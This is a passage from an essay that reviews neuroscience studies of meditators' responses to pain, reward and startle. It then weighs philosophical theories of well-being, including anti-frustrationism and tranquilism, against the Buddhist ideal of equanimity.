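The study in *Can You Feel the Burn?* was also a randomised trial. Some of the novices took the eight-week mindfulness-based stress reduction course, some took a health course of the same length, and others were put on a waiting list. Both courses included walking, for example, but the health course taught it for fitness rather than awareness. People in both courses reported that the heat was less unpleasant afterwards.

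The researchers then looked at two *neural signatures*, patterns of brain activity that earlier teams had found with machine learning. One mostly tracks how strong a painful stimulus is, and the other tracks influences such as expectation and a sense of control. Only the first fell significantly more after the mindfulness course than after the health course, and only barely (*p* = 0.050), although the theory would predict a change in the second. The researchers suggest that beginners spend much of their time attending to physical sensations, which may alter the sensations themselves.

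Long-term meditators gave much lower pain ratings than novices, but unexpectedly, neither neural signature differed between the groups. According to the editorial, people who report relief from a placebo also show no reduction in their neural signatures. The meditators' lower ratings could therefore come partly from expecting less pain, or from knowing how a meditator ought to answer. However, meditators who had spent more hours on retreat had lower ratings and a lower second signature. The study's explanation is that people drawn to meditation start out more reactive to pain and practice brings them back to normal. This is possible, but testing it would require a study that follows people from before they start meditating.

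### Measuring aversion directly

The two ratings don't clearly match the stages of the Buddhist sequence. A rating of unpleasantness seems to measure feeling tone, which equanimity should leave unchanged while it weakens the craving that follows. When an expert finds the heat less unpleasant, her feeling tone may have changed while her reaction to a given amount of unpleasantness stayed the same. A defender of the theory could point out that people probably include their worry and resentment when they rate unpleasantness, but then the rating combines feeling tone with the reaction to it, and the theory treats these as separate.

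Nicolardi, Simione and colleagues (2022) tested the theory more directly in *The Two Arrows of Pain*. They gave brief, painful electric pulses to 12 Theravāda monks and nuns from monasteries in England and Italy, who averaged about 25,800 hours of practice, and to 12 people with 50 to 250 hours. After each pulse, participants rated the pain, their aversion to it and their *identification* with it, meaning how far they felt personally involved. They did this at rest and during focused attention, open monitoring and loving-kindness meditation. Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*, later analysed electrical brain activity from 19 monastics and 15 less experienced meditators in the same body of data. The table compares each group's results during meditation with its results at rest.

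| | Ratings that fell | Practices in which brain responses changed |
|---|---|---|
| Monastics | Pain, in loving-kindness only; identification, in all three; aversion, in none | Focused attention and open monitoring |
| Less experienced meditators | Pain, in focused attention and open monitoring; aversion and identification, in all three | Loving-kindness |

Equanimity should weaken aversion, but the monastics' aversion didn't change when they meditated. They may already have been so calm at rest that there was no aversion left to reduce, which would fit the lasting trait that Buddhist training aims at. Or they may have judged their own aversion more strictly than people with a hundred hours of practice did. The monastics could take stronger pulses before calling them painful, but among them, those with more practice tended to report more pain. This finding counts against the claim that practice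 makes pain go away, though the discourse about the two arrows doesn't make that claim.

Nicolardi's group also used *Granger causality analysis*, which tests whether earlier values of one rating help to predict later values of another. In both groups, aversion and pain predicted each other, and identification predicted pain. If these links are causal, and not due to a third factor such as tiredness, then the mental reaction to pain (the "second arrow") makes the pain itself worse. This is a good reason to work on one's aversion, but it means that a calmer person should feel less pain, not the same pain with less distress.

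Kolev and colleagues found that early brain responses, which reflect the arrival of the pain signal, were the same during meditation as at rest. Later responses, which reflect how people appraise the pain, did change. The theory predicts this pattern, but the same researchers had previously found that experienced meditators suppress the early signal even at rest. The brain responses also did not match the pain ratings in the table. In both groups, brain responses changed during exactly the practices in which pain ratings had not fallen. The team tested many brain measures in few people and did not register its analysis in advance, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

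Brief practice doesn't reliably help either. *Waiting for pain* reports that a ten-minute mindfulness recording did not lower people's pain ratings for a procedure they were about to have. Telling people to worry seemed to raise the ratings, which would fit the parable of the two arrows, but the overall test found no significant difference between the groups. *Can You Feel the Burn?* cites one meta-analysis that found a small benefit from mindfulness for chronic pain, and another that found no good evidence that it reduces the severity or distress of acute pain.

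Pain is also less threatening in the laboratory. The heat lasts seconds, and volunteers know its cause and can stop the experiment. Chronic pain tends to be less intense than laboratory pain but more unpleasant, because patients don't know what is wrong or how long it will last. An expert who stays calm while her wrist is heated has shown that she can separate a sensation from some of the distress it usually brings. Her calm in the experiment doesn't establish whether she would be as calm about a diagnosis, or whether her life goes better because of this ability.

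### Good surprises

If equanimity applies to pleasant things too, meditators should react less to rewards. A common way to study this is with *prediction errors*. Some of the brain's dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward a person gets, $r$, and the one she expected, $V$:

$$\delta=r-V$$

The error is positive when Marta gets praise she didn't expect, near zero when she gets the praise she always gets on Fridays, and negative when a Friday passes without praise. This may be part of why people get used to good fortune, since $V$ soon rises to match $r$.

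Kirk and Montague (2015), in *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, scanned experienced meditators and non-meditators of the same age while both groups learned to expect rewards. The meditators' brains responded less both when outcomes were worse than expected and when they were better. Good surprises apparently lose some of their force for meditators, along with bad ones.

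A later experiment randomly assigned beginners to eight weeks of mindfulness training, another kind of training, or a single mindfulness session. According to *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*, the mindfulness group had a weaker response to positive prediction errors than the group given the other training. This was true for both primary rewards, such as food or drink, and secondary ones, such as money. But the posterior insula, a brain region that registers the state of the body, responded more strongly to primary rewards in the mindfulness group, whether or not people expected them.

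The error response can shrink either because a person expects less reward or because she responds less strongly to the same error. Researchers usually measure it by comparing responses to expected rewards with responses to unexpected rewards or omissions. Suppose a drink is worth 1 and most people come to expect 0.9. Someone who had let go of her expectations might expect only 0.3, while someone with blunted emotions might expect 0.9 but respond at half strength.

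| | Drink comes as expected | Drink comes as a surprise | Expected drink doesn't come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Expects less | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Responds at half strength | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

The difference between the first two columns is 0.9 for most people, 0.3 for the person who expects less and 0.45 for the blunted person. A researcher would see a weaker error response and less disappointment in the last two. But the person who expects less still finds every drink a mild pleasant surprise, which fits Ricard's idea of enjoyment without craving. The blunted person gets less out of every drink, which is closer to depression.

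The insula result supports the first explanation, which the researchers also favour. They suggest that attending to the present makes predictability matter less without dampening the response to the reward itself. But the insula could have responded more because people paid closer attention to the taste, whether or not they liked it any better. Asking people to rate how much they enjoyed each drink and how much they wanted another would be a better test, and would be the closest equivalent for pleasure to the two pain ratings.

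The evidence about responses to unpleasant things is similarly ambiguous. The review *Mindfulness Training* cites research in which meditators' brains responded less to negative pictures, and treats this as resilience. A weaker response is probably useful when the picture shows a snake, but less obviously desirable when it shows an injured child. The retreat study offers some reassurance, because meditators in it looked sadder than the controls when they viewed scenes of suffering.

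### Wanting things afterwards

*A meta-analysis of the association between mindfulness and motivation* combined 34 studies and found little support for the worry that people who respond less to rewards might stop trying to get them. In the 27 studies that compared people, more mindful people were more motivated overall and slightly more likely to do things for their own sake. In the few that trained people in mindfulness, the training raised motivation a little.

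Mindfulness was not significantly related to *amotivation*, or seeing no reason to act, when the analysis included one study with an extreme value. Without that study, the correlation was −0.28, so more mindful people tended to report less amotivation.

Oberleiter, Wainig and colleagues (2022), in *No Effects of a Brief Mindfulness Intervention on Controlled Motivation and Amotivation*, randomly assigned 91 people to listen to a guided meditation or to a control condition, and asked about a personal goal before and after. The meditation did not change amotivation or *controlled motivation*, which is acting because of pressure or reward. So a short session doesn't seem to make people lose motivation or free them from chasing approval. A Buddhist teacher would have wanted controlled motivation to drop somewhat, since working hard for the director's praise is one of the things Marta has to let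 go of.

All this evidence is about people with jobs and goals who meditate a little. Monks give up careers, money and sex, but mostly by choice. To show whether a monk has lost motivation or is only motivated by different things, a questionnaire would need to cover what he is still keen to do, such as teach or look after a sick friend.

### One monk and a loud noise

Expert meditators are so rare that some researchers study only one. In *Meditation and the Startle Response*, Levenson, Ekman and Ricard (2012) tested a monk with about 40 years of practice. They played him a burst of noise that lasted a tenth of a second and reached 115 decibels, about as loud as a rock concert. He heard it during focused attention meditation and during *open presence* meditation, in which the meditator rests in awareness without choosing an object. For comparison, he also heard it while distracting himself.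 The researchers recorded his face and his body's responses.

According to *More Meditation, Less Habituation* (2015), the monk was Ricard himself. Loudspeakers hidden behind his head played the noise without warning, and the experimenters ranked his startle by how much his facial muscles moved. He reacted less during open presence than when he was not meditating, and less than a group of other people did.

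A startle begins before anyone can decide whether to have one, so Ricard probably couldn't fake a small one. A single case can show that something is possible, and comparing a person with himself rules out many differences between people as explanations. But if the one meditator tested has an ability, the share of similar meditators who have it could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%, even if he had been picked at random. Ricard was not picked at random. He co-wrote the study and had a reputation as an exceptional meditator.

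It is also unclear whether the theory predicts a smaller startle. A startle seems to belong with the first arrow, which strikes the well-taught disciple too. An equanimous person could jump at a bang and be calm a second later, while an irritable person who hardly jumped might complain about it for hours. To learn about equanimity, one would want to know how people react after the startle.

### Jhāna in the scanner

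The first imaging studies of jhāna also used one person. *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* tested predictions about the brain based on meditators' descriptions of these states. If awareness of the outside world dims, the areas for sight and hearing should be less active than at rest, and if inner speech fades, the language areas should be less active too. Both predictions were confirmed. Activity also fell in an area that helps people sense where their bodies end, while the prediction about focused attention got weaker support. These results fit the discourses, in which deliberate thinking stops at the second jhāna. The study also treats jhāna as a way for a person to stimulate her own reward system.

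Dennison (2019), in *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, used EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) to study practitioners of jhāna. He compares jhāna with anaesthesia, deep sleep, coma and some epileptic states, because brain activity in all of them is very different from normal waking. People don't choose those other states, and scientists generally consider them unconscious, whereas a meditator enters jhāna on purpose and stays aware.

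More recent studies use scanners with 7-tesla magnets, which produce more detailed images than standard scanners. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025) scanned one meditator during 27 runs of jhāna and asked for descriptions of the experience. They found three brain states that distinguished jhāna from ordinary activities. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* also used a 7-tesla scanner, and examined how consistent the patterns are when a single meditator repeats the practice.

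Repeated scans of one meditator make the results for him more reliable, but they don't show whether other meditators would produce the same results. The studies also rely on the meditator to say which jhāna he is in, and researchers have no independent way to check. Someone who has read the *Visuddhimagga* knows that rapture should fade after the second jhāna and may describe his experience accordingly. This worry would be smaller if several meditators from traditions that describe the stages differently showed the same brain patterns at the same stages. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* also combines 7-tesla scans with first-person reports, but it comes from the same research group as Treves's study, and a study from another laboratory would be a better check.

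If the reports are accurate, people in jhāna can feel great pleasure without getting anything they want. That would not by itself be evidence of equanimity, because a meditator could feel rapture for an hour a day and still be irritable the rest of the time, or come to crave the rapture. Scanning meditators during ordinary activities, or asking their spouses how they behave, might be more informative about equanimity than scanning them again during jhāna.

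### Measuring a gap in experience

Cessation is harder to study, because the meditator reports a period with no experience at all. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events* describes 29 EEG recordings of one man, a meditation teacher and co-author of the study. He was 50 or 51 and had practised for 26 years, or about 23,110 hours. In 16 recordings he practised a form of insight meditation that inclined him towards cessation, and in the other 13 he meditated on images that arise behind closed eyes. The researchers used involuntary movements in the recordings to identify when cessation had occurred. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also examines one experienced meditator's cessations.

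*Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* is a 7-tesla study of longer cessations in several people. It defines consciousness as the presence of any subjective experience, including perception, feeling tone and the sense that the experience is one's own. The evidence that such experience was absent comes from what people reported afterwards, because anyone able to report during the state would be experiencing something.

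A person who remembers nothing may have experienced nothing, or may have had an experience without forming a memory of it, as can happen with some sedatives. Unusual brain activity at the time of the reported gap makes it more likely that something real happened, but doesn't show which of these it was. Patients also report a gap after general anaesthesia, but they seldom describe it as the highest happiness.

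For Sāriputta, the absence of feeling was itself the happiness. Brain scans could not confirm this, because it is a claim about what is good, not about what the brain does. Researchers could test the more modest claim, mentioned in *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, that cessation leads to lasting insight and clarity. They could compare people before and after a first cessation, and ask those who live with them whether they had become easier to live with. If they had, the benefit would lie in the waking life that followed, which people do feel, so it would not settle Sāriputta's claim about cessation itself.

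## Can equanimity be what makes a life go well?

Almost everyone would agree that equanimity is useful in daily life. Some Buddhists make the stronger claim that a good life consists in freedom from suffering and craving, so that a person who has it needs nothing else for their life to go well. This may be a new theory of well-being or an old one in Buddhist terms. Want-satisfaction theory seems the hardest to reconcile with it.

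### Ten wants

Suppose Marta has ten wants of equal strength. She gets six of them, including good health and a happy marriage. She doesn't get her old job back, a bigger salary, an apology from the director or a house by the sea. After a year with a meditation teacher, she stops wanting those four things. Many years later, she stops wanting anything.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, describes four ways to measure how well a person's life is going from the total strength of her met and unmet wants. *Totalism* counts the met wants, *proportionalism* takes the met wants as a share of all her wants, *differentialism* subtracts the unmet wants from the met ones, and *anti-frustrationism* counts only the unmet ones, as a loss.

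| | Ten wants, six met | The four unmet wants dropped | All wants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number met, $m$ (totalism) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Share met, $m/(m+u)$ (proportionalism) | 0.6 | 1 | undefined |
| Met minus unmet, $m-u$ (differentialism) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Number unmet, $u$ (anti-frustrationism; lower is better) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the four unmet wants makes Marta better off on every measure except the number met, which stays the same. Someone could therefore advise her to give up wanting the house by the sea without relying on Buddhist ideas. If met wants add anything to a life, dropping all ten would deprive her of all that good. Only anti-frustrationism implies that a person who wants nothing is as well off as anyone can be.

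Awakened people do want things, though. Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, borrows another scholar's example that even the Buddha could be motivated to go on his daily alms round without craving its results. Similarly, an awakened nun might want only to collect her food and teach a student, and do both. Nobody could have a higher share of wants met or fewer unmet wants. But she has only two met wants to Marta's original six, and on met minus unmet wants she only ties with Marta at the start, when Marta still had unmet wants.

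A bodhisattva, the ideal figure of Mahāyāna Buddhism who aims to free all living beings from suffering, does worse. Suppose this want has a strength of 10 and the bodhisattva also has the nun's two wants. Since beings are still suffering, the bodhisattva has 2 met and 10 unmet, which gives a share of 0.17 and a difference of −8. On every measure, this is worse than Marta's result at her most disappointed. A theorist could avoid this by counting only wants about a person's own life, but the account would then leave out the bodhisattva's compassion.

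Counting wants also can't distinguish the nun from someone who is ill. Hemmerich discusses Anna, a depressed woman who has lost every want except to lie in bed all day, and gets to. Her share of met wants is 1 and her number of unmet wants is 0, so by both measures she is as well off as the nun.

Measures that rise with met wants have the opposite fault, because a person can score higher just by forming wants that are already met. Hemmerich imagines Gertrude, who on turning 80 forms the want to live past 70, then past 65, and so on. If Marta added five wants like this to her original ten, her number met would rise to 11, her share to 0.73 and her difference to 7, though nothing had happened to her. The advice to "want what you have" may sound like a suggestion to do this, but Hemmerich separates forming a want from feeling glad or grateful, which may well do a person good. If the advice works,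 it is probably because of the gratitude.

### Is a met want better than no want?

Fehige (1998) introduced anti-frustrationism in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, arguing that having a want and meeting it is exactly as good as not having it. Fink (2013), in *Better to Be a Renunciant*, reaches much the same conclusion from Buddhist premises. If you don't get what you want, you would have been better off not wanting it, and if you do, you have only filled a gap that the wanting created. For example, smokers satisfy more cravings than non-smokers but are no better off for it.

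One objection to living without craving is that appetite makes a meal more enjoyable. The Greek philosopher Diogenes is said to have put off eating and drinking so that he would enjoy them more. Fink replies that by the same reasoning people should hit their hands with hammers to enjoy the relief. He thinks that the pleasure of relief never outweighs the discomfort before it, and that people can enjoy a meal without having craved it.

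His claim about relief is a guess, and probably wrong about mild appetite, which is hardly unpleasant and can make a dinner much better. His claim about enjoying a meal is more plausible, but it creates a problem for him. If enjoying a meal without craving it is good, then someone who eats it with pleasure is better off than someone equally free from craving who feels nothing, so freedom from craving isn't the only thing that matters.

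Fink also uses "desire" for the feeling that something is missing. His argument therefore supports giving up cravings, but not every want. He accepts this, and says a person can go for a walk with a destination in mind without being attached to getting there.

Anti-frustrationism has another problem. If unmet wants count against a life and met ones never count for it, no life can score above zero, and a long and happy life with a single weak disappointment scores below zero. According to Hemmerich, the philosopher Peter Singer, who once tentatively held a view like this, suggested setting a baseline of tolerable disappointment. If the baseline were 5, Marta's four unmet wants would give her a score of 1 and a life worth living, and two more would take her to −1. But nothing in the theory explains why the baseline should be 5, and Singer concedes that setting one seems ad hoc. Fehige instead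 accepts that no life scores above zero and that any disappointment puts a life below it.

### Wanting to stop wanting

The wish to be rid of craving may lapse once it has served its purpose, like a raft left on the far shore, but it poses a further puzzle for want-satisfaction theory. Suppose Marta wants to have no wants at all. While she has this want, it is unmet, because it is itself a want. Once it is gone, she has no want left to satisfy. So if only current wants count, her want can never be satisfied, however peaceful she becomes.

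The puzzle disappears if she wants to be free from craving instead. She can still want that after she has achieved it, just as a healthy person can want to be healthy. This solution depends on the difference between craving and wholesome desire. *Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) similarly distinguishes cravings, which people can't help having, from "reflection-based desires", such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals.

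In practice, the wish to be free from craving can still become a craving, as when a beginner grows furious with herself for not being calm yet. Trying hard to fall asleep also gets in the way of sleep, yet most people manage it by going to bed and letting the effort lapse. This suggests that the meditator's wish isn't self-defeating in principle, but it doesn't show how often meditators get stuck.

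Want-satisfaction theory also faces its own paradox, which is harder to escape. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow imagines someone who wants, with strength 10, to be badly off, and whose other wants leave her well-being at −6. If this want is satisfied, her total is 10 − 6 = 4, so she is well off and the want is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, her total is −10 − 6 = −16, so she is badly off and the want is satisfied. A penitent who thinks she deserves misery might have a want like this. A Buddhist's want to end craving is different, because he thinks he will be better off without craving.

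### Four readings of Buddhist well-being

Harris compares Indian Buddhist texts with the main modern theories of well-being and finds that a narrower form of each theory would fit the texts. A Buddhist could hold that only states of mind matter, but she would have to exclude most of the pleasures that Bentham and Mill counted, leaving states of mind free from pain and craving and accompanied by virtue. The texts seldom mention awakened people enjoying pleasures, and never treat such enjoyment as the aim of practice.

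A Buddhist want-satisfaction theorist would count only what a person would want if she fully understood how unsatisfying ordinary pursuits are. Harris notes that someone might understand this and still want a career, in which case she would benefit from having one. He suggests that Buddhists would reply that no such person exists, but there seems to be at least one counterexample. In the blog post *Beyond the removal of suffering* (2017), a Buddhist who admires monks writes that the texts have never quite convinced him that theirs is the best life for people, and that the joys of household life are worthy. One could say that he hasn't fully understood the teaching, but if that is always the answer, nobody could be a counterexample.

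Virtues are the most natural items on a Buddhist list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. According to Harris, Charles Goodman reads the Buddhists as valuing both virtues and pleasant states of mind for their own sake. Damien Keown holds that nibbāna consists of virtuous states that are good in themselves. Harris isn't persuaded that the texts show this, because people can praise compassion highly and still value it only because it helps end suffering.

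*The Cessation of Suffering and Buddhist Axiology* (Breyer 2015) defends the simplest reading, that the cessation of suffering is the only thing good in itself, at least for Pali Buddhism. On this view, a person who didn't suffer and didn't care about anyone would lack nothing good in itself, whereas on Keown's reading she would be badly off.

Harris thinks Buddhists can leave the choice between theories open, because their analysis of suffering already justifies the monk's life. Some of their arguments locate the problem in the world. In a poem about the Buddha's life, the young prince turns away from a roomful of courtesans, saying that he would delight in such things if there were no old age, disease or death. Other arguments locate the problem in the craving mind. One discourse describes a leper who scratches and burns his sores, which gives him a little enjoyment but makes them worse.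 Harris takes this to mean that the enjoyment is itself a kind of suffering, not a good that the later pain outweighs.

The leper is a convincing picture of addiction, but few people will think it describes an evening with an old friend. Harris grants that friendship, raising children and an occasional evening at the theatre resist this criticism to some extent. He replies by appealing to the suffering of conditioned things, which concerns a person's whole situation. He compares it to an abusive relationship, in which the good weeks aren't really good because the victim knows that the violence will return. Similarly, a high salary may be bad for a person because it keeps them in a miserable job. This argument works only if ordinary life as a whole is like the relationship or the job. Someone who expects to be reborn many times without escape may well think it is, but a person who expects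 one life, and has had more good days than bad, has much less reason to.

The choice between theories also matters more than Harris allows. His narrowed theories may all rank monks above bankers, but they differ on people who are calm without being wise. A man kept content by pills might do quite well if only freedom from suffering counts, and badly if virtue does.

The emotional state view is a more modest way to make equanimity central. If happiness is a person's emotional condition as a whole, a steady mind could be a large part of it. But this would leave open how much happiness contributes to a good life compared with other things, such as honesty or friendship.

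### Tranquilism

Gloor's theory is the most exact account of good experiences as freedom from craving. He holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for a person if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need to change something about her present experience, because she imagines a better one or because something bothers her. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. On this view, pleasure is valuable because it fills the mind and drives out cravings, so more pleasure adds no value once the cravings are gone.

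Suppose Marta is at her desk, longing to be at the beach. A colleague starts telling a funny story, and she forgets about the beach. She hasn't got what she craved, yet nothing is bothering her any more. Gloor concludes that her craving was bad, not the lack of a beach. A want-satisfaction theorist could reply that Marta still wants the beach, even when she isn't thinking about it. Gloor would call that a preference, and he leaves open whether meeting people's preferences matters as well.

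Gloor contrasts his view with hedonism by describing a woman lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. She learns that she can have the most intense pleasure of her life if she walks through the cold for a minute. It will last two hours, and she will have forgotten it by the time she next wakes up. Hedonists seem bound to tell her to go, whereas Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people would probably agree with him, but the example makes that easy, since she is sleepy and won't remember the pleasure. People also stay in bed when they ought to get up, so our sympathy with her doesn't show that the pleasure would be worth nothing.

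The case for tranquilism is stronger with pain. Gloor mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. If there is no reason to spare someone a pain she doesn't mind, then ordinary pain is bad only because we feel a need for it to stop. The meditators who rated heat as just as intense as novices did, but less unpleasant, seem to have moved some way toward not minding pain.

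Tranquilism also handles depression better than counting wants does. A depressed person like Anna may have lost the drive to change her situation and still urgently need to feel different. That need is a craving, so she would score badly. But someone who had become numb and didn't mind it would score as well as a sage.

Gloor credits Buddhism as an inspiration, but his definition covers only the craving to change an experience, and Buddhists also count the craving for it to continue. When the director praises Marta and she wishes the moment would never end, she feels no need to change anything about it, so the moment is perfect on Gloor's definition but full of craving in Buddhist terms. He could widen the definition to include the demand that an experience continue, but then some of the happiest moments in people's lives would count as flawed.

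In reply to the example of holding one's newborn child for the first time, Gloor says that much of the experience's value comes from its place in a person's life, and that it would lose a good deal of its appeal if it rested on false memories. He doesn't deny that such experiences matter, only that their value lies in the experience taken on its own. Tranquilism by itself is therefore a theory of good experiences, and Gloor says people can combine it with the view that achieving their goals is also valuable.

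### The sage and the dreamless sleeper

If a situation is a problem only when somebody experiences it as one, there is no problem in dreamless sleep. Gloor accepts that unconsciousness is therefore among the best states. On this view, a dreamless sleeper is as well off while asleep as the Buddha was when he reached enlightenment. If Marta slept for twelve hours a night instead of eight, she would spend four more hours in one of the best states.

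The best Buddhist reply is that awakening ends craving permanently, while the sleeper still has her habits of craving when she wakes. Harris's account of conditioned suffering supports this reply. He finds fault even with neutral moments, because they belong to a mind in which craving, anger and jealousy can return at any time. He compares this to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you. The insecurity is bad, and it remains even when an employee has a good afternoon.

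This reply distinguishes the sage from a sleeper who will wake up, but not from someone who never wakes. A Buddhist who believes in rebirth can say that death doesn't end craving. A Buddhist who doesn't must either accept that a painless death is as good for a person as awakening, or admit that waking life contains some good besides the absence of craving.

Sāriputta's claim that there is happiness where nothing is felt runs into the same difficulty. On hedonism, such a state is better than a painful one and worse than a pleasant one. On the emotional state view, it can't be happiness, because a person who feels nothing has no emotional condition. It could still be good in the way that health is good, since people don't usually feel their health either. Fink similarly likens freedom from craving to not being ill. But we value health partly because it allows us to do and enjoy other things,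 and during cessation the meditator does and enjoys nothing. The relief from suffering makes cessation better than pain, but not as good as a happy morning.

Gloor thinks his view makes sense of Epicurus's claim that death is nothing to us. Critics reply that death deprives people of the pleasures they would have had. That reply is strong if pleasures are good in themselves, but if experience can at best be free from craving, the dead are missing nothing. The same reasoning implies that an empty world is better in terms of well-being than one with many happy people and a few who suffer. Gloor accepts this, but adds that other considerations, such as the goals of existing people, can outweigh it.

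The Center for Reducing Suffering groups tranquilism with other "minimalist" views, which do without the idea of an independent good. It says that on any such view that isn't egoistic, life can still be worth living for its positive roles. A sage can teach and comfort people, and a sleeper can't, so others have more reason to want the sage. But being more useful doesn't make the sage's life better for her.

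### The prisoner who stops minding

An *adaptive preference* is a want that a person has scaled back to match what they can get. If a woman doesn't want an education because nobody in her village would let her have one, her contentment is poor evidence that she is well off. Critics can say the same of a monk who no longer wants comfort or company.

Hemmerich tests the theories with the case of Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She could probably escape through a secret tunnel, but another prisoner offers her a pill that is certain to remove her wish for freedom permanently. Suppose that Beth, like Marta, has ten equal wants, six of them met, and that freedom is one of the other four.

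| | Takes the pill | Escapes | Tries to escape and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number met | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Share met | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Met minus unmet | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Number unmet | 3 | 3 | 4 |

On anti-frustrationism, the pill is as good as a successful escape and carries no risk, so Beth should take it. Hemmerich calls this absurd and says that the other three measures avoid it, which is true if the tunnel is likely enough to work. But if her chance of escaping is below two in three, the pill is also better on the share of met wants, and below one in two, it is better on met minus unmet as well. These thresholds stay the same however strongly she wants to be free. The tunnel is always the better choice only on totalism, which is also the measure on which awakened people do worst.

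Defenders of the contemplative ideal can answer that Beth doesn't need the pill, which would remove her aim. Non-attachment is meant to remove only her demand that she succeed. A calm Beth could dig every night and sleep soundly afterwards. This is the best reply to the objection, but tranquilism doesn't explain why the calm digger is better off than the contented prisoner, because neither has any craving. To explain that, one has to say that being free or getting what she wants is good for Beth.

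Why a person stopped wanting something also matters. Harris retells the story of Bhaddiya, a king who became a monk and kept exclaiming "what bliss" while he meditated. The other monks assumed he was daydreaming about his riches. He explained that as a king he had lived in constant fear of losing his wealth, despite all his guards, and that only now was his mind at ease. Since Bhaddiya had been rich, he can't have stopped wanting wealth because it was out of reach. It would be harder to rule that out for a boy whose parents sent him to a monastery at seven.

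One could ask whether a contented person would want what she lacks again if she could have it. This would identify someone who is only pretending not to care, but not someone whose upbringing has removed the want. It may be more useful to ask whether she knew the alternatives and whether anyone else gains from her contentment. Adapting to something nobody can change, such as the loss of a foot in the *Zhuangzi*, is much less worrying than adapting to a restriction that other people could lift.

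### Love and grief

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam and devoted to his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and that a pill would replace all this with new tastes and raise his lifetime well-being. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts the example so that he would abandon them all to read science happily and obsessively. If only contentment matters, he should take the pill. John Rawls called people who would give up any loyalty for a more satisfying life "bare persons", and the essay discusses whether such a person can really cherish anyone.

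On the *preference-affecting* view favored in the essay, it is good to satisfy the wants people have but neither good nor bad to create new wants and satisfy them. New contentment therefore can't simply make up for the loss of an attachment the person wanted to keep. On a version that counts the wants Marta has now, the four she gives up could still count against her, unless she was glad to be rid of them. This suggests judging meditation by whether people lose something they would have refused to give up beforehand, as Marta would if she went on a retreat to cope with stress and came home serene but indifferent to her husband.

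Some Buddhist texts ask people to give up love of this kind. Harris mentions one that urges married bodhisattvas to scorn their wives, and another that praises living alone at the foot of a tree. Modern teachers mostly want people to stop being possessive without ending the relationship, so it matters whether love can survive without possessiveness.

Fink says that while waiting for medical test results, he would be much better off not caring how they turned out, because the relief of good news is probably small compared with weeks of worry. But suppose the tests are Marta's husband's. If she didn't care about the results, she would be calm, but he would have good reason to feel hurt. This makes it look doubtful that equanimity is what makes a life go well. Fink also says, however, that people can appreciate what they have without clinging to it. Marta could hope for good news and take the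 afternoon off to go with her husband without spending the two weeks before it imagining his death, and he would have little reason to doubt that she loved him.

If the news is bad, Marta will grieve, but an awakened person might not. Harris reports that the texts disagree. According to the discourse about the two arrows, awakened people feel bodily but not mental pain. In many Mahāyāna texts, though, a bodhisattva feels mental pain out of compassion, and in one Pali passage the Buddha hesitates to teach because teaching fools would be "wearying and troublesome". Harris sees no objection in principle to mental pain that doesn't come from craving. If he is right, Marta's sorrow could be a first arrow, and her anger that this is happening to her would be the second.

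Panaïoti (2014), in *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals?*, asks whether Buddhists can coherently want both freedom from suffering and boundless compassion. They can if "suffering" means only the distress that craving adds, but not if it includes every painful feeling, since someone who is never hurt by other people's pain has limited compassion. On the narrower meaning, though, an awakened person's life can still contain a lot of pain. Someone who says that the absence of all suffering is the only good must regard Marta's love for her husband as a risk she would have done better to avoid, while someone who thinks that love is also good in itself can say that it was worth the grief.

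### Calm and injustice

People who are calm about their own treatment may be easier to mistreat. Anger motivates people to attend meetings and shows others that someone has gone too far. Ricard replies that sadness about an injustice, such as the Dalai Lama's over Tibet, is compatible with a sense of direction and confidence in one's resolve to bring about a better world. If the Buddha could go on his alms round without craving, a calm person should be able to join a protest march.

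Studies of meditators don't settle whether calm people still care about others and the world. Some meditators looked sadder at scenes of suffering, which suggests that they do, but other people's preference for environmentally friendly outcomes weakened after mindfulness training. The answer may depend on what else meditation teachers tell their students.

Suppose Marta's old hospital stops paying the nurses for overtime. One nurse complains, and another learns to stop wanting the money. According to anti-frustrationism, satisfying a want is no better than losing it. So as far as the nurses' wants go, the hospital would do them as much good by talking them all out of wanting the money as by paying them. This case is like the prisoner's pill, except that here the hospital profits.

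The best reply is that being wronged is different from being badly off. The hospital owes the calm nurse her money whether or not she minds, and she can demand it without being miserable. She may even last longer in a long dispute, because setbacks won't wear her out so quickly. But if equanimity were all there was to a good life, she could demand the money only for the sake of justice or her colleagues, not for her own sake. It is more natural to say that the money would be good for her too, since she could use it to take her children on holiday, and that she can recognize this without being distressed about it.

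### How much of a good life equanimity can supply

The view that freedom from craving is the whole good is a distinct theory. It differs from hedonism because it implies that the most intense pleasure is no better than contentment, and from want-satisfaction theory because it implies that forgetting a craving is just as good as satisfying it. It is also hard to believe unless one believes in rebirth. A person who expects only one life would have to accept that she has nothing to gain by waking up tomorrow, and that Beth loses nothing by taking the pill. Someone who expects many lives, most of them painful, has far more reason to think that ending rebirth is what matters.

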